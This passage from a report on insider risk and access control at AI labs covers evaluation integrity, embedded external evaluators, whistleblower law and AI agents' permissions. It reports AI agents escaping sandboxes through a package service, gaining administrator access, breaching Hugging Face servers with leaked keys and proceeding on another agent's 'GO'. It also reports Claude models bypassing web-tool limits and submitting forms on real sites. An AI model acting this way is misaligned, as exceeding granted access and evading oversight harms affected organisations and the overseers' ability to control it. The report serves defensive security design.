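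Unclear boundaries can also make it risky to consult outsiders. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers and a program manager who had allegedly shared sensitive details with an outside testing group. The three dispute OpenAI's account of their dismissal, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

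For most insights, informal limits on sharing seem worth the small burden they impose. Formal compartments make sense for a few methods that would save a competitor a great deal of money or time, if someone regularly checks whether those methods are still secret. Separate buildings and travel restrictions are much harder to justify unless the lab expects a determined state to target a particular insight and has already blocked the easier ways to steal it.

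A lab can also let a few experienced reviewers look inside every compartment for errors and duplicated work. In the earlier calculation, adding ten reviewers to the 20 people who already knew everything would raise the yearly chance of losing all ten secrets from about 2% to 3%. That added risk could be reasonable if the reviewers catch even one serious mistake that the teams would have missed.

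## Access to evaluations and to their results

A frontier AI company runs most of the tests used to decide whether its own model is safe to release. The testers handle dangerous material, and colleagues have a reason to want influence over the questions and scoring if a bad score could delay their launch. Safety researchers on other projects may be the first to notice a problem with the results, even if they have no part in the testing.

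### What there is to protect

Held-out questions are test questions that the company keeps out of training data. If they leak, the company needs new ones, which may take specialists months to write.

Some tests also produce hazardous text. A list of questions about growing a virus mostly reveals what its writers worry about. The graded answers are more dangerous because an expert has marked which ones are correct, so a thief doesn't have to guess where the model went wrong.

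Testers often use a version of the model without safety training, sometimes called a "helpful-only" model, because refusals hide what the model can do. If the ordinary version refuses 95 of 100 dangerous questions, testers learn little about what it could tell someone who gets past the refusals. People can misuse a helpful-only version without copying its weights, as with the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview with its biology filters off. A lab should give this version its own short list of users, make it available only through the testing service and set each person's access to expire. The same rules should cover checkpoints from before safety training, which may be stored in an ordinary research folder.

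Raw results include the model's answers, the scores and the records of failed runs. A bad result can mean a company has to add safeguards or postpone a release, so it is valuable to competitors and unwelcome to the people waiting to launch.

### Leaked questions and FrontierMath

Suppose a model can really answer a share s of the questions in a test, and a share c of the questions has leaked into its training data. If it answers every leaked question correctly, its score is:

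s × (1 − c) + c

With s at 30% and c at 20%, the score is 44%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this inflated score causes a false alarm, which is expensive but fairly safe. Leaks do more harm in a test of refusals, because a company that trains its model on the test prompts will get a good score even if the model still answers the same requests when they are reworded.

Test writers often put a unique string of characters in their files so that companies can filter those files out of training data. This helps prevent accidental training on the test, but it doesn't stop someone who wants a better score from doing so deliberately.

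Access to test questions can damage trust even without evidence of misuse. This happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the work only after this announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

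Epoch said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but said he couldn't vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. As a remedy, Epoch prepared a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and published an account of what OpenAI could see.

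The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably more computing power and an earlier set of problems, so the low score doesn't prove that it cheated. A comparison from January 2026 is more informative. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20, the opposite of what memorization would produce, though the numbers are small.

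A holdout set is also hard to keep secret once it is in use. When a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions. For stronger protection than a verbal promise, the tester can retire each question after use, run the test in an environment that the developer's researchers can't open, or ask the developer to delete the records.

### Changing a result without changing a score

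Someone with a stake in an evaluation's result can distort it by choosing which runs to report, without changing any marks. Suppose a company must add safeguards if its model answers at least half of a set of dangerous questions, and the model's true rate is 55%. Each run draws 100 fresh questions from a large bank, so the score varies by about five points from run to run. If a manager orders five runs and reports only the lowest, the reported score will average about 49%, which is below the threshold for adding safeguards.

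The manager could also use a weak harness, the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its work. OpenAI notes that a harness can change how well a system uses tools or recovers from mistakes. A reviewer who checks only the answers and scores would miss both kinds of manipulation, so the record has to include every run and the complete setup.

Nick Leeson could hide his losses at Barings because he effectively ran both the trading and the records. A lab takes a similar risk if the team that wants to release a model also controls its scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved in that direction by placing biological and cyber risk assessment in the teams that build the systems. The article also gives the case for the change, which is that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. Engineers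 who know a model well may design better tests for it, but they don't need permission to discard runs or change scores to do so.

### When too few people see the results

A lab can restrict results so tightly that nobody outside the project can challenge them. Suppose executives read in a one-page summary that a model scored below the danger threshold. The summary omits that a quarter of the runs crashed and that the program counted each crash as a wrong answer. A researcher who read the run records might spot this in minutes, but the lab has limited access to the project team because some of the answers in the records are hazardous.

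The hazardous information in evaluation results is usually in particular passages of the model's answers, so a lab can hide those passages from most reviewers and still show them the scores, the setup, the failed runs and the reasons for any correction. A few people with the right expertise also need to read the full answers, and at least one of them should work outside the project.

### Who may do what

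One workable division of access looks like this:

| Role | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
| Test writers | Write questions and answer keys | Train the model |
| Training team | Supply the model; learn its score and general weaknesses | Read held-out questions |
| Test runners | Start runs under a machine account | Edit questions, keys or results |
| Graders | Mark answers without knowing which version of the model gave them | Change a mark after submitting it |
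| Two correctors from different teams | Add a correction together, with a reason | Delete the original mark |
| Decision-makers | Read all results and decide on release | Change the threshold after seeing the score |
| Safety reviewers outside the project | Read results and record objections | Edit anything except their own comments before filing them |

Nobody should be able to edit the test plan, the model's fingerprint, the list of runs, the original scores, the corrections or the recorded objections. A lab can keep these in append-only storage, which allows new entries but not changes to old ones. Each entry can also contain a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an entry breaks the chain. An administrator with full control could rebuild the chain, so the lab should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company.

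A small lab may not have enough people for seven separate roles. Test writers can also grade, for example, but the people who want to ship the model should not control its scores.

### One test before a release

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model could help someone overcome laboratory problems in making a biological weapon.

1. Two biologists write 120 questions. The evaluation lead files a plan that sets the danger threshold at 60%, specifies the harness and allows one run per question, with a repeat only if the software crashes. An outside evaluator receives the plan's fingerprint.
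2. The training team supplies the release version and a helpful-only version. The testing service records a fingerprint of each.
3. A test runner starts the job. Its machine account can read the questions, send them to these two models and add results to the record. Its permissions expire after three days.
4. The graders mark the answers. The release version refuses almost everything. The helpful-only version answers 73 of the 120 questions correctly, or 60.8%, which is over the threshold.
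5. An engineer on the project argues that three questions had faulty answer keys. The model had received credit for all three, so removing them would leave 70 correct answers out of 117, or 59.8%, just below the threshold.
6. A biologist who didn't write the questions examines the complaint and agrees. The correctors add the new score, but the first one stays in the record with the name of the person who asked for the change.
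7. The decision-makers see both scores. A safety reviewer objects that random variation in such a test is about 4.5 points either way, so the correction tells them very little about whether the model is safe. Her objection goes into the record before they decide.

Even if the engineer was right about the answer keys, they may have asked only because the score was inconvenient. Nobody would have examined three faulty questions that lowered the score. A fairer rule is to check every key before the test, or to recheck all 120 if anyone challenges one. The lab could also treat any score within five points of the threshold as crossing it. This will delay some harmless models, but it removes much of the incentive to argue over individual questions.

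### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that such testing misses harm during internal use and weaknesses in the developer's own monitoring. Its main example, which a test of the finished product could not have caught, is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

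Governments have also had more access than ordinary customers. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, access to helpful-only versions of its models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute gets this access by agreement with the companies.

In autumn 2026, several companies promised to go further by embedding evaluators, outside staff who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, and said METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them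 to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on September 12. Ten days later, the company published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. The program in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, has four partners:

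- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped."
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Its access includes checkpoints, samples of the model's behavior and monitoring records from that run.
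- Transluce, a research organization, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because readers can at least see where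 evidence is missing.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than "employee level" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its project and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

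In September, more than 100 researchers and others had set out stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A company's right to require redactions conflicts with full editorial control, though evaluators shouldn't publish a company's training methods or instructions for making a weapon.

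Embedded evaluators are insiders too, and a spy would value a place on such a team. But ordinary least privilege works badly for them, because they often can't know which records matter until they look around, and a company that approves each file can steer them away from its mistakes. A better arrangement, similar to RAND's closed environments for research on weights, lets evaluators read widely on company machines but take very little data out. Their accounts close when the project ends.

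### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a "breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment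 to safety* (2026) states, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three dismissed employees gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in separate posts. Korbak said managers had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and thought the company had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

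Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on. They say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. They also worry that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

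Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she told them she no longer needed it. She said the executive's messages appeared among her own, and that when she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If this is accurate, an expiry date on the permission would have protected both her and the executive. OpenAI hasn't publicly responded to these details.

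The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed which rules it says the three broke or what information they shared. It may have good reasons for this, but outsiders can't check its account without those details. The researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favorably. Both sides could be partly right if someone broke a rule that OpenAI had never explained clearly.

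Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, gave a similar account. He said the leak was a document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. He also said managers told him they had fired him instead of warning him because of a security memo. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November. The narrow terms of the new program are closer to the restrictions the researchers feared, though nothing public shows that the dismissals led to those terms.

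Clearer rules would help both sides in a dispute over what staff shared with an evaluator. Before the evaluator arrives, the lab can list the topics each staff contact may discuss freely, the material that needs approval, and a person who must answer questions within a day. If contacts send files through a shared channel that keeps copies, investigators can later see which files the evaluator received.

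### What whistleblower protections cover

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee, or use a contract to silence one, for reporting either of two things:

- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident
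- a violation of the law itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. In court, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

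OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's safety framework under California's SB 53. An OpenAI safety employee who learned that managers had skipped a test promised in the framework could therefore be protected in reporting this. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or most other employees. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected violations of law, but a risky decision may be legal.

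Neither law clearly protects an employee who takes a concern only to METR, a journalist or the public. A 2024 open letter by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Federal trade secret law has a narrower exception, for confidential disclosures to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

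Companies' own policies can add to these protections. OpenAI prohibits retaliation in its policy on raising concerns, recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies and has run an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, compared frontier companies' published policies and called OpenAI's the most comprehensive public commitment. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none at the time.

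Tight access to evaluations can weaken these protections without violating them. Someone who sees only that a result was "below threshold" may have no reasonable cause to believe that anything is wrong. Safety staff therefore need standing permission to read evaluation results and the records of runs, even for projects they don't work on. This is a deliberate exception to least privilege.

An access policy should also state that a protected report is not a security violation, and tell employees how to make one without copying hazardous files. Employees can cite the record's number and fingerprint, and an investigator can then request the original. Since nobody can edit that record, employees have less reason to take a private copy in case it disappears.

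Access logs can also reveal who reported a problem, particularly if only a few people opened the file. Managers named in a report should not be able to search those logs. If they want to dismiss the reporter or remove their access, someone outside the managers' chain of command should first review the reason. The review shouldn't protect an employee who also stole files, but it should check whether the company gave the same treatment to others who broke the same rule.

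## AI agents and tools that hold employees' permissions

In the release test described earlier, the job that put questions to the model ran under a machine account with a short list of permissions, which expired after three days. An AI agent that an employee starts on her own laptop may have far looser access. An agent is a program in which a model chooses a series of actions, such as opening files, editing code or starting jobs, and carries them out through other software. It can get the permissions for those actions in several ways:

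- It can borrow its user's permissions. The agent runs under her login, so the storage service receives her token and treats every request as hers.
- It can run under a machine account. A code-review agent that serves the whole company needs access to every repository that anyone might ask it to review, so its account can end up with more access than any one engineer has.
- It can find stored keys. Engineers leave passwords and keys in scripts, settings files and old messages, and a program that can read the file can usually use the key.

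When an agent uses an employee's permissions, a log that records only the account name can't show whether the employee or the agent made a request. That question is part of the dispute between Cubist and Xin Jin.

### Why surplus access matters more with agents

Most of an employee's surplus permissions do no harm because she has forgotten or never knew about them. But an agent with the same permissions may try every folder it can open when looking for a missing file. At one action every two seconds, it could try 300 permissions in ten minutes.

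Agents are also likely to run into access that someone granted by mistake, and they may use it and carry on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of records from its recent internal evaluations that found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of this compromised systems outside the environment.

Agents read web pages, emails and code that other people wrote, and text in them can change what an agent does next. If the agent runs under an employee's login, an outsider who wrote that text may get some use of her permissions without stealing her password.

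### Internal search assistants

A company's search assistant answers questions using documents, code and messages from across the business. To index them, it usually needs a machine account that can read nearly all of them. When someone asks a question, the assistant should search only the material that person is allowed to open. If it searches everything and relies on the model to leave out restricted material, someone may get that material by rewording the question.

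Even a correct check only enforces the existing access lists. Suppose someone mistakenly shared a folder of launch plans with all staff two years ago, and nobody has opened it because they don't know it exists. An employee who asks the assistant what the company will release in the spring could now get the answer from that folder in seconds.

The assistant can also combine facts that are harmless on their own. Room bookings, travel calendars and a purchase order might together reveal a secret government contract. When Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal agent about meeting rooms, an access check might not have blocked the request, because most staff could probably have looked up the same facts.

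An assistant's answers can also expose restricted information. If a cleared researcher asks a question in a channel with forty members, the assistant checks only her permissions, but everyone in the channel can read the answer. Training an internal model on restricted documents creates a harder problem, because the weights have no access list for individual facts, and anyone who can use the model may be able to extract them. A lab can leave its sensitive compartments out of the shared index and give each one a separate index, but researchers will then have to search for related work by hand.

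### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The main model involved was for internal research only. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or to contact one another. But they could get software packages from an internal service, which could reach the internet to download them.

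The agents used the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet. By June 26, they had administrator rights over it. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, and a security alert flagged more on June 27, but the responders decided not to halt the evaluation, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). After the service broke down in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access, but the agents had internet access again by July 8.

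Two days later, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face keys that were exposed online and still had permission to write data. From there, agents eventually ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtaining more credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Agents also went deeper into OpenAI's own network between July 13 and July 19, gaining full administrator access to a research cluster and reaching its cloud secrets. International Business Times reports that they accessed hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. A stored secret is a password or key that a program uses to log in to another system, so control of one cluster can give access to many others. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

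A list of only the agents' own permissions would have looked reasonably short, because the internet access belonged to the package service, which the agents could use to act for them. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara test, a review has to include every service the agent can call and what that service can do. Even that review would have missed part of the problem, because permissions depend on the software that enforces them, and the agents also exploited flaws that nobody had known about.

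Agents may also accept approval from one another. In their messages, one agent recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Such refusals help less than they would among people, because a lab may run thousands of copies of the same model and an attack needs only a few of them to go ahead.

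An alert about unusual use of credentials exposed the activity on July 19. Access monitoring worked better here than in any of the national laboratory cases, but the alert came more than a week after the agents first used the Hugging Face keys. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not cover these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done.

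OpenAI has since added isolation between workloads and further controls on access to weights, and it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders to a severe alert would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue. An agent that acts every two seconds can still take 900 actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be automatic for severe cases.

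OpenAI's investigation also suggests an easier precaution, which is to train agents to report that a task is impossible and stop. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some may have had no solution. An agent that can report this and stop has less reason to try to get around its access limits, so OpenAI is now training its models to do so.

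### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

An agent can cause trouble with permissions as ordinary as web access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that a token or fee should have protected, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

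The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and it considers them much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It has withheld the organizations' names and many details, partly at their request, so outsiders must rely largely on its judgment. The form is still a useful example because many systems grant web access as a single permission. An agent may need to read a page about a government service, but it rarely needs to submit anything there.

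Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic had suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents evaluations from affecting real websites as long as the block holds. It also makes some tests less realistic, though many of these can use saved copies of websites instead. The suspension would not have prevented actions outside evaluations, and Anthropic's report also covers internal use.

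A narrower control can leave web access in place. In August, Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect. It checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier will miss some bad actions and stop some harmless ones, so it works best in addition to narrow permissions.

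### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30 suggested that an engineer's compromised laptop had given the attacker access to a service that could submit withdrawals. The company had found no sign that anyone stole the private keys to its wallets. About $3 billion of the money was already frozen.

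The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the hackers, whom it identifies as North Korean, compromised two software engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. They then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. On October 20, they had used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

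Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that this tool was the only new element. In his view, the other steps were familiar and did not require an AI model. They included the reuse of credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in the subject, but his description fits the published sequence of steps.

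The AI tool was the newest part of the attack, but it may not have been the most important, since the attackers might have found another way to reach those computers. A narrower deployment permission would have limited what they could do from any engineer's laptop, and a company can narrow that permission without knowing anything about AI. The tool matters mainly because an impostor who takes over an employee's account can also gain the access held by an internal assistant.

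*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. A company that withdraws credentials also has to end any agent sessions the engineers started, because an agent with its own key can keep working after the company disables its user's login. Segal says employees who run a malicious file during a job interview have a reason to hide it, since reporting it reveals that they were looking for another job. He suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish them.

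### An agent asked to fix a training script

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a training script that crashes when it loads a checkpoint. She starts the agent on her laptop under her own login.

| Resource | What the agent inherits | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Read and change every repository she can | Read one repository and propose a change to it |
| Checkpoints | Read and overwrite those of four projects, three of them finished | A small dummy checkpoint with random weights |
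| Training data | Read the full dataset | A few hundred examples |
| Cluster | Start jobs on hundreds of chips | One chip for an hour |
| Messages and documents | All her email, chats and shared folders | The error report |
| Stored keys | A storage key that eight people share | None |
| Internet | Any site her laptop can reach | Approved software packages |

An agent running a script under an employee's account could do damage without any attack. If the script crashes because the disk is full, the agent may delete old checkpoints to make room. The employee's account allows the deletion, and the log will show that she did it.

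A safer system gives the agent a separate identity, so the log records the agent, the engineer who started it and the task. The agent works on an isolated computer that contains only the items in the last column, and it uses a key that expires after two hours. It edits the script, tests it and proposes the change. Another engineer reviews the change before a restricted account installs it.

The agent's permissions should come from the task, without automatic inheritance from the engineer, but they also need an upper limit. If T is the set of permissions the task needs and U is the set the engineer holds, the agent should get only the permissions in both:

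A = T ∩ U

If an agent's access isn't limited to what its user is allowed, an employee could use the agent to open a compartment that she can't enter herself. The same limit can apply when an agent delegates work to another agent, so that access never grows from one step to the next. Agents that serve many people need this check for each request, because their machine accounts may have far more access than any single user is allowed.

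With the narrow version, the agent has to stop and ask if the crash occurs only with the real checkpoint. The engineer could then run that test herself, or use a service that loads the checkpoint and returns only the error message. If this happens several times a day, she will be tempted to go back to running the agent under her own login, so the lab has to block that option and make the restricted route quick.

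### Limits of the remedies

Someone has to work out what access each task needs, which is hard to predict for agents for the same reasons it is for people. A lab can start with access templates for common jobs, such as fixing a script or summarizing results, and adjust them when agents are refused something they needed. Past logs are a good guide to what ordinary programs need, but the needs of an agent that plans its own steps may be harder to predict, as a person's are.

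Short-lived keys reduce the risk from forgotten accounts more than the risk from AI agents. A key that expires after two hours will no longer work by the time someone finds it in an old script, but an agent that acts every two seconds can take 3,600 actions in those two hours. Each key should therefore work only for one agent on one machine, which also prevents agents from sharing it, and should limit how much data the agent can access.

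Narrow permissions also no longer limit the harm an agent can do once someone accepts its work. The repaired script will run under the training job's machine account, which can read and write the weights, so a harmful line in the script would have that access however little the agent had. Reviewers therefore matter as much for an agent's code as for code that people write.

Human approval works for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting backups, publishing files, paying money or submitting a form to an outside organization, but it works badly if every action needs it. Suppose an engineer runs five agents, and each takes 200 actions a day. If 1% of those actions need approval, the engineer has to consider ten requests a day, which is manageable. If 10% need it, there are a hundred requests, and most people will start approving them without reading, as they do in access reviews.

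Approval has to come through a system that agents can't write to, or a message like "GO" from an agent may count as permission. Using a second AI model as the approver saves time, but a copy of the same model may make the same mistakes as the first. Two-party authorization by people is still worth the delay for the few actions that could release model weights or destroy the only copy of something.

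### Insiders with unreleased models

AI can also make a human insider more capable. The allegations in both the Akhter and Alfozan cases include asking AI tools for help. Employees of a frontier lab may have access to stronger models.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also have helpful-only versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests.

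The guide breaks the risk into means, motive and opportunity. Access controls reduce opportunity, but they leave insiders with the added means that an unreleased model gives them. This weakens the common assumption that an employee with little technical skill can't do much with the access they have. FBI agents once doubted Wen Ho Lee's skills, but an investigator at an AI lab should hardly ever rule someone out for lack of skill.

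Delaney and colleagues would measure the added danger of the internal model by comparing it with models that are already public. If a public model completes 40% of a set of test attacks, an insider gains little from an internal model that completes 45% but a great deal from one that completes 80%. The comparison is useful for deciding how much protection one model needs, but it can hide a growing problem. When public models improve, the internal model's measured added risk falls, even though every insider has become more capable.

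The guide also recommends that companies report roughly how many employees and contractors can use each internal model, fine-tune it or access its weights, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. Those counts would be more informative than a statement that access is "restricted." The guide recommends giving the details on insiders to regulators confidentially, since a description of the defenses could help someone get around them. It does not measure how often insiders misuse models.

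*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that builds on the guide, proposes that each company keep an inventory of its internal models, including those that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and the systems each one can reach. Models that pose more risk than the company's leading public model would get stronger security by default. The essay judges companies' current security to be broadly equivalent to RAND's SL3. That seems generous for insider threats, since Anthropic admitted in February that it couldn't yet defend against sophisticated insiders. The essay itself cites an April 2026 incident in which a contractor's access let an unauthorized group use Mythos Preview.

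A lab could treat the use of each unreleased model as a permission like any other, with a list of users and an expiry date. Keeping a new model from most employees would slow their work and leave more of its faults for customers to find. Helpful-only versions, which lack refusals, are easier to restrict because few people outside testing need them. The rest of the staff can use the version that refuses, if testers check that it also refuses dangerous requests from authorized employees.

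## Vetting staff and detecting misuse of permitted access

A lab that removed every unnecessary permission would still have employees who need dangerous access for their work, and any of them could misuse it. The lab can vet people before and after hiring them and monitor how they use their access. Both are difficult because the system permits the insider's actions, so theft can look like ordinary work. Disloyal insiders are also rare, so even a good test will mostly flag innocent people.

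### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Around the time of the Wen Ho Lee case, the US Energy Department expanded polygraph screening at its laboratories. A polygraph records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the science of this screening and includes a calculation for 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The calculation assumes a more accurate test than the research supports.

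Examiners have to choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The table shows two choices and applies the same rates to a lab of 4,000 people with four spies.

| Workforce and setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 |
| 10,000, strict | 2 of 10 | 39 |
| 4,000, sensitive | About 3 of 4 | About 640 |
| 4,000, strict | About 1 of 4 | About 16 |

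If p is the share of spies in the workforce, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal employees who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If 0.1% of staff are spies, and 80% of spies and 16% of other staff fail the screening, then 0.5% of those who fail, or one in 200, are spies. If the lab has only one spy, the share falls to about one in 800. For half of those who fail in the original example to be spies, the failure rate among other staff would have to be about 0.08%, which is 200 times lower.

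The National Research Council called the evidence for polygraph screening "scanty and scientifically weak" and concluded that federal agencies should not rely on it. The council thought the test might still deter people or prompt confessions, since many believe it works, but warned that overconfidence in it could lead officials to relax other precautions. Trained spies may also know how to beat it. Ana Montes, a US defense intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, passed a polygraph in 1994 and kept spying until 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's polygraph program shrank from covering more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

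US law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but any screening test can flag innocent people. Software that monitors logs tests staff far more often than a polygraph examiner would. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of staff each working day, a lab with 4,000 employees will get about 1,000 false alerts a year.

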